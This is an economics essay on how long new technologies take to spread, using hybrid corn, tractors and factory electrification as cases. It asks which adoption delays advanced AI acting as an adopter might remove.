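# Would advanced AI remove the human causes of slow technology adoption?

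## What adoption lags are and how long they have been

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use by a stated share of those who could use it. Economists have studied these lags since the 1950s because a new technology brings no economic gain until people use it, and wide use has often come decades after the first working model. Adoption takes time because people have to learn that a technology exists and what it is good for, firms have to reorganize their work around it, someone has to build the roads or wires it needs, and governments have to settle the rules. If AI could do most skilled work, including the learning and reorganizing, would the human part of this delay remain? Answering that requires knowing how long lags have been and how much of their length can be traced to people.

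Economists divide the life of a technology into invention, when someone finds a new method; innovation, when that method becomes a usable product; and diffusion, when the product spreads through an economy. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, traces this division to Joseph Schumpeter. In solar power, the invention was the silicon solar cell, which Bell Labs made in 1954. The innovation was panels that a power company could buy and connect, and their diffusion is still going on. Where one draws these lines affects every figure that follows, since a lag measured from the first prototype includes years of product development that a lag measured from the first sale leaves out.

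Diffusion has two dimensions, which economists call the extensive margin (the number of adopters) and the intensive margin (how much they use the technology, and for what). Fink and colleagues report that by mid-2023 ChatGPT alone drew roughly 500 million users a month. This figure measures only the extensive margin, so it doesn't distinguish users who made one trivial request from users who handed over half a day's work, and the economic difference between those two is enormous.

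### The S-curve

If one plots the share of potential users who have adopted a technology against time, the result usually looks like a stretched S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a long flat top. Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn in 1957, and the logistic function has been the standard description ever since:

F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(-b(t - t0)))

Here F(t) is the share that has adopted by time t, t0 is the date when half have adopted, and b sets how steep the curve is. F equals 10% when e^(-b(t - t0)) equals 9, which happens (ln 9)/b years before t0, and F equals 90% the same number of years after t0. The climb from 10% to 90% therefore takes 2(ln 9)/b, or about 4.4/b, years. If the climb takes 20 years, b is about 0.22.

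At that steepness the technology gains about 5.5 percentage points a year at the midpoint, where adoption is fastest. Getting from 1% to 10% takes another 11 years. For most of that time the number of users doubles about every three years, but at least 90% of potential users have still not adopted the technology. A lag needs a stated share because the formula gives a different lag for each one. If half of all potential users have adopted 30 years after the invention, and b is 0.22, the adoption lag is 20 years for a share of 10%, 30 years for half and 40 years for 90%. The lag is shorter if adoption starts earlier, which lowers t0, or spreads faster, which raises b, and a cause of delay may affect either one.

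Some potential users never adopt, so economists add a ceiling below 100% to the curve, and anyone forecasting from the early years has to guess where it lies. The curve also describes only the number of adopters. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer followed a logistic path once depth of use was measured. A good fit also doesn't show why people waited, because Fink and colleagues describe two families of models that both produce an S. In one, potential users learn from earlier adopters; in the other, firms differ in size and skill, and each adopts when the technology comes to suit its own circumstances. These two explanations have quite different implications for what a faster learner would change.

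### The measured record

Data on the share of adopters are scarce for most countries and most of the past two centuries, so Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used quantities such as the tonnage of steamships in service or the number of trucks on the road. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, they found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. Countries adopted newer technologies sooner after invention than older ones.

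Comin and Hobijn infer the lag from the shape of each country's usage curve. In their model, a technology keeps appearing in new versions. The first few versions a country adopts raise use quickly, but later ones add less, so growth in use slows. If one country's curve is still steep when another's has nearly straightened, then, other things equal, the first country started later, and the amount of bend gives an estimate of the date. The draft of their paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) applies this method to steam and motor ships, measuring lags from an American steamboat patent of 1788. The estimated adoption dates are 1813 for the United States (a lag of 25 years), 1868 for Argentina (80 years), 1901 for Japan (113 years) and 1959 for Nigeria (171 years).

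Because the lags vary so much, the average leaves out a lot. In the draft, the mean lag was 47 years but the median was 35, and differences between technologies explained about three times as much of the variation as differences between countries. Comin and Hobijn also discarded a third of their 1,278 country-technology pairs because the estimate was too imprecise or put adoption more than ten years before the invention.

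Adoption lags fell steadily over time, and the decline began well before computers. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Some of this decline may arise because the data end in 2003, so they cannot include a century-long lag for a technology invented in 1983. But lags fell at almost the same rate among technologies invented before 1950 as among later ones, and for most of the earlier technologies the data run long enough to include late adopters.

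The figure of 45 years covers only the time until a technology arrives in a country, at the start of the S-curve. It excludes the climb to wide use, so it understates the adoption lag defined above. But it also averages over rich and poor countries, so it overstates the wait in places where new technologies usually arrive first. Estimating how long an invention takes to reach most firms in a rich country requires histories of single technologies.

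Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found a mean adoption lag of 42 years and also estimated depth of use. Over time, lags in Western countries (a group that includes Japan) and the rest of the world converged, while depth of use diverged. On their fitted trend lines, the typical lag for an invention of 1820 was about 37 years in the West and 79 elsewhere, while for an invention of 1983 it was about 11 and 14. On similar trend lines, after allowing for differences in income, depth of use outside the West fell from a little over half the Western level for an invention of 1820 to about a quarter for one of 1983. They estimate that differences in adoption lags account for a significant part of the widening income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and that differences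 in depth of use account for the widening in the twentieth.

Fink and colleagues have since expanded the set to 31 technologies, adding renewable energy, electric cars and mobile networks. They find a mean lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their estimates. The last column gives their figures for depth of use, converted into percentages of the level in advanced economies.

| Technology | Start of the clock | Mean lag in years | Relative depth of use |
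|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Mobile phones, personal computers and electric cars all have a starting date of 1973, but the lag for electric cars was more than twice as long as for the others. So a late date of invention does not guarantee a short lag. Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure, scalability and policy support may explain the differences among green technologies. But lags also differ partly because their starting dates mark different stages. The 37-year lag for electric cars starts with a General Motors prototype, whereas the two-year lag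 for 4G starts with a commercial launch in Norway. The 4G figure therefore leaves out development, which makes up much of the figure for electric cars.

The figure of 135% needs similar care. Fink and colleagues take the mobile networks as a sign that depth of use has begun to converge for the newest technologies. However, they measure these networks by how many people live within reach of a signal, so the result is good news about coverage but weak evidence of how much people use the networks.

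### Physical, social and institutional lags

None of these studies explains the delay. Comin and Hobijn say that explaining adoption lags is outside the aims of their paper, and their model uses a single cost of adoption to represent every obstacle, so it treats a missing railway, a sceptical manager and a hostile law alike. Comin and Mestieri mention interest groups, missing roads and scarce credit as possible brakes on depth of use but do not rank them. An earlier version of Comin and Hobijn's paper, covering 19 technologies in 21 countries, did link longer lags to low education and lack of openness to trade. But these are traits of whole countries and could slow adoption in several ways. Poor schooling, for example, might do so because managers misjudge a machine, because nobody can repair it, or because a state that runs schools badly also builds roads badly. It would therefore be a mistake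 to attribute some fraction of the 45 years to human causes.

What one can do is sort delays by what sets their pace.

A physical lag is a delay caused by the need to build, replace, move or test material things. Cars needed roads, filling stations and repair shops as well as factories, and these took time to build no matter how much people wanted to drive.

A social lag is a delay caused by what people inside firms, or their customers, know, trust, want or resist. For example, firms that wanted telegraphs and telephones in the 1870s needed engineers and operators. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025), an essay on slow adoption, reports that those skills were scarce until training programmes caught up with demand.

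An institutional lag is a delay caused by laws, liability, standards, public bodies or decisions that need collective agreement. An example from the same essay is Britain's nineteenth-century "Red Flag" laws, which kept cars to walking pace behind a person on foot, however good their engines were.

A thought experiment helps to tell the three classes of delay apart. If everyone concerned already understood the technology, wanted it and permitted it, any remaining delay would be physical. If all the equipment were already in place, any remaining delay would come from people who still had to learn about the technology or be persuaded to use it, or from an authority that had yet to decide. Many real delays mix the classes, though. A road takes years to build, but first a parliament has to fund it and landowners have to give up the land. Long-distance telephony needed lines, trained operators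 and an agreed system of numbers and exchanges, so a historian could reasonably assign the same decade of delay to any of the three classes.

Even a complete list of the human causes of delay, with the length of each in years, would not be enough to work out how much time removing them would save, because the saving also depends on whether the delays overlap. Suppose a new vehicle needs five years of lawmaking and ten years of road building. If both happen at the same time, the wait is ten years, and eliminating the lawmaking saves nothing. If road building cannot start until the law has passed, the wait is fifteen years, and eliminating the lawmaking saves five. Once the other steps are fast, the slowest necessary step is the bottleneck and sets the pace of the whole process.

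Human-bound causes of delay are those that work through human learning, habits, interests or decisions. Social lags consist of these causes. Institutional lags mostly do too, since people have to draft laws and vote on them. Physical lags depend on them least, though people decide how many crews to send and how long a test must run.

### AI as the thing adopted and AI as the adopter

AI can be either the technology being adopted or the adopter, and arguments about it often switch between the two. Like the telephone, AI is a technology that people and firms take up quickly or slowly, with its own S-curve and depth of use. But an AI system that runs a workshop, or does its purchasing, would itself decide whether to install a new welding process, and would have to learn to use it.

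How quickly AI spreads is poor evidence of how quickly AI-run firms (firms in which AI systems do both the work and the management, whoever owns them) would adopt other new technologies. Suppose that only one manufacturer in twenty is AI-run twenty years after this became possible. AI would then be a slow technology, and a critic who expected caution from boards, insurers and customers would have been right. Yet those few AI-run firms might take up a new process within a month of its publication, while their competitors need six years.

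The rapid adoption of ChatGPT is also no evidence of how soon an AI-run firm could re-equip a foundry. Hundreds of millions of people tried it within its first year, but they needed only a browser.

The two questions are connected because AI can't adopt technology for firms that have not adopted AI. If AI-run firms stay rare and small, their speed will barely change the average for the whole economy. If they grow, or if competitors have to imitate them, the average might change a great deal. The two sides of the debate can both be right for a time because they focus on different questions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology and will spread at the pace of human and institutional change, are mainly discussing how AI itself gets adopted. Those who expect AI workers and AI-run firms to avoid the human causes of delay are mainly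 discussing AI as the adopter.

"Advanced AI" here means AI that can do nearly all the work a skilled person does at a computer, including learning on the job. Nobody has built such AI yet, so the question about adoption is conditional: if it existed, which delays would go and which would stay? Whether and when it will exist is a separate question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, and attributes part of the disagreement among forecasters to a failure to say which of these they mean. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69 years between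 the two dates should not be read as the researchers' own estimate of an adoption lag, because, as the review notes, a change of wording can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

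## How people learn about a technology, and why they wait

People can't adopt a technology before they hear of it, and most want some proof that it works before they pay for it. A worker who read everything and forgot nothing would seem able to remove this delay. How much time that would save depends on which of the two explanations of the S-curve is right.

### Contagion and thresholds

In the contagion account, people adopt a technology after hearing about it from someone who already uses it. Economists borrowed the model from the study of epidemics, and its simplest form is

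dF/dt = bF(1 - F)

The left side is the speed of adoption, measured as the share of potential users who adopt per year. On the right, F is the share who have already adopted and can tell others about the technology, 1 - F is the share who have yet to adopt, and b measures how often the two groups meet and how persuasive those meetings are. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to hear from, and slow at the end because few people are left to persuade. The equation's solution is the logistic curve.

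The equation has an awkward feature. If nobody has adopted yet, F is zero, so dF/dt is zero too and adoption never begins. In 1969 Frank Bass, who studied marketing, published a version that avoids the problem:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 - F)

Here p is the yearly chance that a non-user adopts because of something other than existing users, such as an advertisement or a newspaper article. The term qF is the extra chance that comes from existing users, which grows with their number. Suppose p is 0.01 and q is 0.4. A little over 1% adopt in the first year. Once 30% have adopted, each remaining person has a yearly chance of 0.01 + 0.12, or 13%, so adoption rises by about 9 percentage points a year. It reaches half of all potential users after about nine years. If p were 0.1, that would take less than four years. If p were larger than q, adoption would be fastest on the first day, so there would be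 no slow start.

"Contagion" can cover several motives. *Diffusion By Learning*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about an economics paper, distinguishes mere contact with users from conformity, where people adopt because enough of their group has, and social learning, where they wait until they have seen enough evidence from other people's experience. Better access to evidence would speed up social learning but would do little for someone who is waiting for the neighbours to approve.

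In the threshold account, each user adopts when the technology starts to pay, and the S-curve comes from differences between users. Suppose a machine costs $1,000 a year to own and saves $10 an acre. It pays on farms of more than 100 acres. If the cost falls to $800, or a better version saves $12.50 an acre, it pays on farms of more than 80 acres, and the farms between 80 and 100 acres now buy one. Most farms are of middling size, with a few very large and a few very small. A steadily falling threshold therefore brings in a few farms, then many, then a few again, which produces an S-curve even if every farmer knew everything about the machine from the day it went on sale.

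Deciding which account fits a technology requires knowing what the adopters had heard about it and what they stood to gain. Good evidence on both exists for two American farm technologies.

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, yields more than ordinary corn, but seed saved from it does badly, so farmers have to buy new seed every year. The rural sociologists Ryan and Gross (1943) asked farmers in two Iowa communities when they had first heard of hybrid seed, when they had started to use it and who had influenced them. According to *Agricultural Innovation*, an encyclopedia article, 10% of the 259 farmers they interviewed had adopted it by 1933 and a further 30% by 1936. By 1941 all but two were using it.

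The same article puts the average time from first hearing of the seed to adopting it at nine years. The pamphlet *How Farm People Accept New Ideas* puts it at seven years for Iowa. Ryan and Gross's *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* reports that the seed went from the end of its experimental stage to almost universal use in little more than ten years. Either average is most of that period, so most farmers must have heard of the seed early, and most of the delay came between hearing of it and adopting it.

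Farmers typically first heard about the seed from salesmen, but their neighbours persuaded them to plant it. This fits the contagion account well. Farmers also ran their own trials. Almost nobody planted hybrids on all his corn land the first time, and each trial took a whole growing season. Arena Magazine notes that Everett Rogers, who popularized the study of diffusion in 1962, included ease of trial and visible results among the five factors that speed adoption. Hybrid corn had both, since a farmer could plant a few rows and his neighbours could see how they grew.

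Griliches (1957) compared regions instead of individuals in *Hybrid Corn*. He fitted a logistic curve to each state and crop-reporting district, then tried to explain when each curve started, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off. Profitability explained much of the variation in all three. Griliches (1960) explains why in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*. A hybrid suited only certain growing conditions, so breeders had to develop new ones for each locality, and seed companies began where they expected the largest profits. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn land in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so planting the old seed in Alabama in 1940 was hardly a sign that a farmer was slow to adopt.

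Farmers also switched faster where hybrids were more profitable, which was on better land. Hybrids raised yields by roughly 15 to 20% everywhere, so an acre that had yielded 50 bushels gained at least 7.5, while one that had yielded 20 might gain only three. Griliches argued that profit works partly through learning, because people notice a large gain sooner than a small one when results vary from year to year. He accepted that education and status might determine which farmers in a district switched first, but thought these differences mostly averaged out when comparing regions. He also admitted that poor farmers and poor corn land went together so often that it was hard to tell whether poverty or land had slowed adoption.

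Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, doubts that early hybrid corn seed was worth buying. In field tests across Iowa from 1926 to 1933, hybrids beat ordinary corn by about 9% on average, which for a typical farmer meant less than four extra bushels an acre. The seed cost about $3 an acre, and corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so hybrids had to yield about nine extra bushels an acre to cover their cost. At the late-1920s price of 80 cents, fewer than four would have been enough, so the argument is strongest for the worst years of the Depression. Sutch attributes the early sales to heavy promotion by the seed companies and by Henry Wallace, who had founded the largest of them and became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933. During the drought of 1936, hybrids in many parts of Iowa yielded about twice as much as other corn, and better varieties followed.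 The share of Iowa's corn land planted with hybrids rose by 21 percentage points in 1937.

If Sutch is right, many farmers who seemed slow to adopt hybrid seed had correctly judged that they should wait, while some early adopters had trusted advertising. But his account still leaves room for slow learning. Iowa didn't reach 99.5% adoption until 1943, several years after the drought had made the advantage of hybrid seed clear, and Griliches found that seed shortages rarely held farmers back after the first few years.

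### Tractors

Hybrid corn spread quickly by the standards of its time. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, cite a study of 265 innovations in which most took between 15 and 30 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, and calculate from Griliches' estimates that hybrid corn took between 4 and 12 years. The tractor is a better-known example of slow adoption. Only 4% of American farms had one by 1920, according to Arena Magazine, and the number of tractors grew fastest after 1940.

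After adjusting for inflation, an average tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s. Economists who used threshold models, in which a tractor pays above a certain farm size, therefore concluded that farmers who found one worth buying in 1950 should have bought it a generation earlier. One of them, Sally Clarke, estimated that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, there was another who should have bought one but had not. Clarke and others attributed the gap to scarce credit, uncertainty about what the crop would be worth, or the way tenant plantations were organized.

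Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether any such obstacle was needed. The farmers in their model have no habits to overcome and nothing to learn, and they can rent any machine they like. Each year they choose whatever mix of tractors, horses, labour and land earns the most at that year's prices. Manuelli and Seshadri ran the model with the actual wages, prices and interest rates from 1910 to 1960 and an estimate of how much tractors had improved. The number of tractors in the model closely followed the S-shaped curve of the real number.

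Wages and tractor quality account for most of the result. Working with horses takes a lot of labour, so horses were cheap to keep using while wages were low. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level, their model produced about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. An index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, and when they held quality at its 1910 level, the model produced far too few tractors in every decade. Treating a 1910 tractor as equal to a 1960 one therefore makes farmers look slow to adopt.

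The fit is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose the model's parameters to match the data for 1910 and 1960, so they tested only the path between those dates. They also averaged prices over five years, which they say partly makes up for leaving out adjustment costs. A model without inertia that fits the totals doesn't prove that individual farmers had none. Still, the fit removes the usual reason for assuming that inertia explains most of the delay, and it suggests that a perfectly informed farm manager in 1925 would often have kept the horses.

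### Waiting for a better version

Expected improvement can also delay adoption. In 1976 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg pointed out that a buyer who expects a technology to improve soon has good reason to wait, because today's machine will lose value when the next one appears. People who seem to resist a technology may therefore expect it to improve more than buyers do. Renting doesn't avoid the problem, because in the tractor model, owners who expect their machines to lose value charge higher rents to make up for it.

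Suppose a firm can pay $150,000 for a long-lasting machine that will save it $20,000 a year. If it buys now instead of a year from now, it gains a year of savings. But it gives up a year's interest on the price, and it also misses the fall in price during the year. Let s be the yearly saving, P the current price, r the interest rate and g the rate at which the price falls. The firm should buy as soon as

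s > (r + g)P

Suppose the interest rate is 5% and the price falls by 5% a year. Buying now rather than in a year costs the firm 10% of $150,000, or $15,000. That is less than the $20,000 it would save, so it buys at once. If invention speeds up and the price falls by 15% a year, buying now costs 20% of $150,000, or $30,000, so the firm waits. After three years the price is about $92,000, and buying then rather than a year later costs about $18,400, so the firm buys. Faster invention has delayed adoption by three years. The same calculation applies if the price stays fixed and the machine improves, since the price of a given amount of work still falls.

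The wait does not keep growing as invention gets faster. If the price fell by 60% a year, the firm would buy after two years, because the machine would soon be so cheap that waiting longer would save little. Very rapid invention could therefore lengthen or shorten this part of the lag, depending on how fast prices were falling before. In either case the firm is better off waiting than buying on the first day, even though a study of adoption would record a delay.

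### What a faster learner would change

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, describes how advanced AI might learn differently from people. He imagines billions of humanlike intelligences on servers that can copy and merge what they learn. In one version, which he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge, AI agents do different jobs and bring their lessons back to a central model, which combines them. A new AI worker could also read all of a company's messages and files in minutes.

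In Bass's equation, these abilities would raise both p and q. An AI system that reads every published trial doesn't need a neighbour to tell it about a new seed, and if one copy tries the seed, thousands of others can have its results the same day. With p high enough, the slow start to the S-curve disappears.

Cheap evaluation would matter too, perhaps as much as speed. Suppose a new process could save a small manufacturer $5,000 a year, but a proper study of whether it would work costs $20,000. Few owners would pay for the study, and some would never adopt the process. If an AI system could do the study for $50, owners would have little reason to skip it. This might increase the share of firms that eventually adopt the process, as well as the speed of adoption.

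The copies might not share everything, however, because competing firms may refuse to let an AI developer pass on what its system learned in their workshops. Somebody also has to try a technology first, and if results spread instantly, every firm has a reason to let a rival bear the cost of the first trial. Wallace's seed company dealt with this problem by giving selected farmers enough free seed for half their land in return for half of the extra crop. It usually made the offer to one farmer on each lane, hoping that the neighbours would notice.

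The programmer Kent Beck argues that gradual adoption protects a community from the hidden faults of new technologies, because some people find the faults before everyone has switched. If a thousand copies of one AI system reached the same mistaken conclusion about a technology on the same day, they would lose this protection. Their owners could restore it by letting a few copies adopt the technology first, but the rest would then have to wait for the results.

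### Knowledge that exists in one workplace

Much of what a worker needs to know is not in any file. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and a model would be easy to train. Patel thinks this reply misses what makes human workers valuable, which is that they pick up such tasks from a few corrections and some experience. He argues that an AI worker would have to do the same, because it isn't worth building a special training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task.

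Sharing between copies helps less here, because what one copy learns about the slides in one laboratory may be of little use in another that stains them differently. Hybrid corn had a similar limit, since better seed for Iowa did not give Alabama a hybrid that would grow well there. In both cases someone has to repeat part of the learning at each site, and the time this takes depends on how quickly a single learner improves, not on how many copies exist.

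Patel also expects diminishing returns from the lessons that do transfer. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand less. Once a million are at work, he doubts that one more would see anything important that the others had missed. He suggests that the gains may follow a power law, so that going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 would bring the same proportional improvement as going from 100,000 to a million. He uses this to explain why the first company with a learning AI would not get far ahead of its competitors. But it also implies that a moderate number of copies could learn most of what is common to a trade, while the peculiarities of each workplace would take longer to learn.

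Patel argued in December 2025 that AI systems still had no robust and efficient way to learn the skills a particular company needs. As evidence, he pointed out that AI companies were paying for practice environments where models learned to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this spending would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job. This inference is weaker than it looks, because teaching a common skill once may be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel conceded this for tools such as browsers, but not for knowledge specific to one company.

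He thought a leading AI company would probably release something in 2026 that it called continual learning, meaning that a model keeps learning after its initial training, and that this would be a real but partial advance. He thought models might take another five to ten years to learn as well as humans do. On that timetable, on-the-job learning is at an early stage in 2026, and it is still an assumption that advanced AI will be able to learn a workplace as a new employee does. This is one commentator's forecast from before the 2026 models came out, so it isn't evidence of what they can do.

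Iowa gives a rough idea of how much time such an ability would save. If AI systems had run its farms in the early 1930s, they would have read every yield test and, on Sutch's figures, most would have declined to buy hybrid seed while corn sold for 32 cents. After the drought of 1936, they could all have decided to switch within days instead of over several years. Seed companies would then have needed a season or more to grow enough seed, a limit that had mostly gone unnoticed because farmers switched cautiously. The seven or nine years between hearing about hybrid seed and adopting it would have shrunk a good deal, but only by the time farmers spent doubting seed that was already worth buying. Human inertia did not cause the delay before a suitable hybrid existed or before it paid. It was also not the main reason farmers kept their horses until wages rose and tractors improved, and better-informed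 managers would have waited too.

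## Reorganizing existing firms around a technology

An Iowa farmer who chose hybrid seed could plant it in the same fields with the same horses and planter, so most of the delay came before he made up his mind. Many technologies bring another delay after the decision, because a firm gets little from the new equipment until it has rearranged its buildings, jobs and other machines. The standard example is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why measured productivity was then growing disappointingly slowly even though new electronics were appearing everywhere.

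### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) uses the reports of engineers and factory managers who lived through the change to reconstruct it. In a typical factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned metal line shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The shafts and belts ran all day, even if only a few machines were working, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, a room or the entire factory stopped.

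Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. Most motors had less than one horsepower until Frank Sprague introduced reliable larger ones in 1885. Factory owners mostly used the new motors to replace the steam engine and left the shafts, belts and machines as they were. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts, using power carried by wire from a dam upriver.

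This was a sensible way to start, since the owners already had the shafting and had to replace only the power source. But it saved money only in some factories. By 1891 engineers had worked out that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but that a large factory did better with its own steam engine unless it could bring in cheap power from a distance. Many owners who kept their engines therefore had the same good reason to wait as the farmers who kept their horses.

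During the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 separate shops. One department could now work at night while the shafts in the others stood still. Buildings could also take new shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very troublesome to serve with belts from a central shaft.

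Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel was only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the savings were at most 0.75% of total costs. An owner who considered only the savings on coal would have correctly concluded that electricity made little difference.

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafting. It usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive and needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because a shared motor only has to meet the average load of its group, while a separate motor has to meet its machine's peak load. The gain came from being able to put machines anywhere. Owners could arrange them in the order of the work, so materials travelled less. With no belts overhead, cranes could lift heavy pieces in and out of machines, and light reached the floor. Operators could change a machine's speed without leaving their work to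 shift a belt. A breakdown stopped one machine instead of forty, and adding a department no longer meant rehanging the shafts.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, wrote that manufacturers had often reported output gains of 20 or 30%, or more, from electric drive, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from firms that had chosen to convert and were pleased with the result, so the average factory may have gained less. Still, even a tenth of that gain would have been worth more than all the coal that group drive saved. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

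The table gives Devine's figures for all kinds of electric drive together, with productivity in manufacturing set at 100 for 1879.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the following ten. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919 and then rose by half. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) combine the two measures into total factor productivity, which is output relative to capital and labour combined. It grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. The acceleration appeared in 13 of 14 major industry groups,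 which suggests a common cause.

Nobody counted how many factories used each kind of drive, so Devine relied on indirect evidence, such as textbook recommendations and the kinds of machine tools on sale, to date the spread of unit drive to the years after the First World War. If he is right, the surge in productivity came when factories adopted unit drive, almost forty years after the first motor and about twenty years after electric drive began to spread quickly.

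### Why the redesign came so late

Ignorance explains little of this delay. Crocker and his colleagues were discussing cranes, clear headroom and separate motors in 1895. By 1904 most observers expected that nearly all large tools would eventually have their own motors. Yet in 1926 a General Electric engineer still thought it hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all of a plant's operating conditions.

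One reason for the wait was that existing machines were not designed for motors. Toolmakers had always built lathes and drills to be driven by a belt, and bolting a motor to such a machine gave only part of the benefit. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models for unit drive. That year an engineer complained that machine tools needed to be completely redesigned around the motor. In 1928, a textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend.

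Power also had to become cheap and available. In 1909 manufacturers generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they were buying the power for 57% of their capacity. David and Wright report that electrification gained momentum only after 1914–1917, when the real price of power from regional utilities fell substantially. The price fell partly because power stations grew larger and partly because political changes let utilities escape regulation by individual towns and raise capital for regional networks. But David and Wright attribute the slow pace of electrification before the 1920s largely to existing plants, which were still serviceable and not worth replacing.

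Changes in the labor market also contributed to the productivity surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. The hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Firms responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, and David and Wright argue that this change and electrification strengthened each other. Factory layout therefore can't account for the whole surge, and an earlier redesign might not have brought the same surge in 1905.

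An AI engineer in 1905 might have drawn a new layout for each factory in an afternoon and designed a lathe around its own electric motor within a month. That would have removed much of the delay in machine design and settled many of the arguments about group drive. It would have had less effect on the price of power, and it wouldn't have made a sound ten-year-old factory worth tearing down.

### Spending first and gaining later

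A redesign costs money before it earns any. Economists use the term complementary investment for the spending on processes, skills, software and equipment that a technology needs before it pays off. Official statistics measure some of this investment poorly. A lathe counts as investment, but if a firm spends the same sum on working out a better way to run its workshop, that spending is mostly recorded as wages rather than investment.

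*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how reorganization affects measured productivity after a general-purpose technology arrives. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in many sectors and prompts further inventions in them. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and sells $10 million of goods a year. For two years, it takes ten workers off production to design new processes and teach them to the others. Annual sales fall to $9 million, but the firm still pays all 100 workers. In the third year, all 100 work in production again, and the new processes raise sales to $11 million.

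| | Goods sold | New know-how produced | Measured productivity | Productivity with know-how counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10m | none | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1 and 2 | $9m | $1m a year | 90 | 100 |
| Year 3 onwards | $11m | none | 110 | about 105 |

In the first two years, the statistics understate productivity because they leave out the $1 million of know-how the firm builds each year. When the gains arrive, the statistics overstate productivity growth. Measured productivity jumps by 22%, from 90 to 110, but the firm is now also using $2 million of know-how that the statistics don't count. If that know-how has to earn 25% a year to cover its cost and its loss of value, it counts as an input of $0.5 million a year. The firm then makes $11 million of goods from $10.5 million of inputs, so its true productivity is about 5% higher than at the start. On a graph, measured productivity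 dips and then climbs past its old level, roughly in a J shape.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the model to the United States and estimate that counting the intangible assets related to computer hardware and software would put total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. Their 2018 working paper put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004 and found a stronger effect for software than for hardware. Both figures are gaps in the level of productivity. Official figures would have to miss only about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year for the gap to widen from 11.3% to 15.9% in 13 years. The estimates depend on the model because they concern assets that official accounts measure poorly or not at all.

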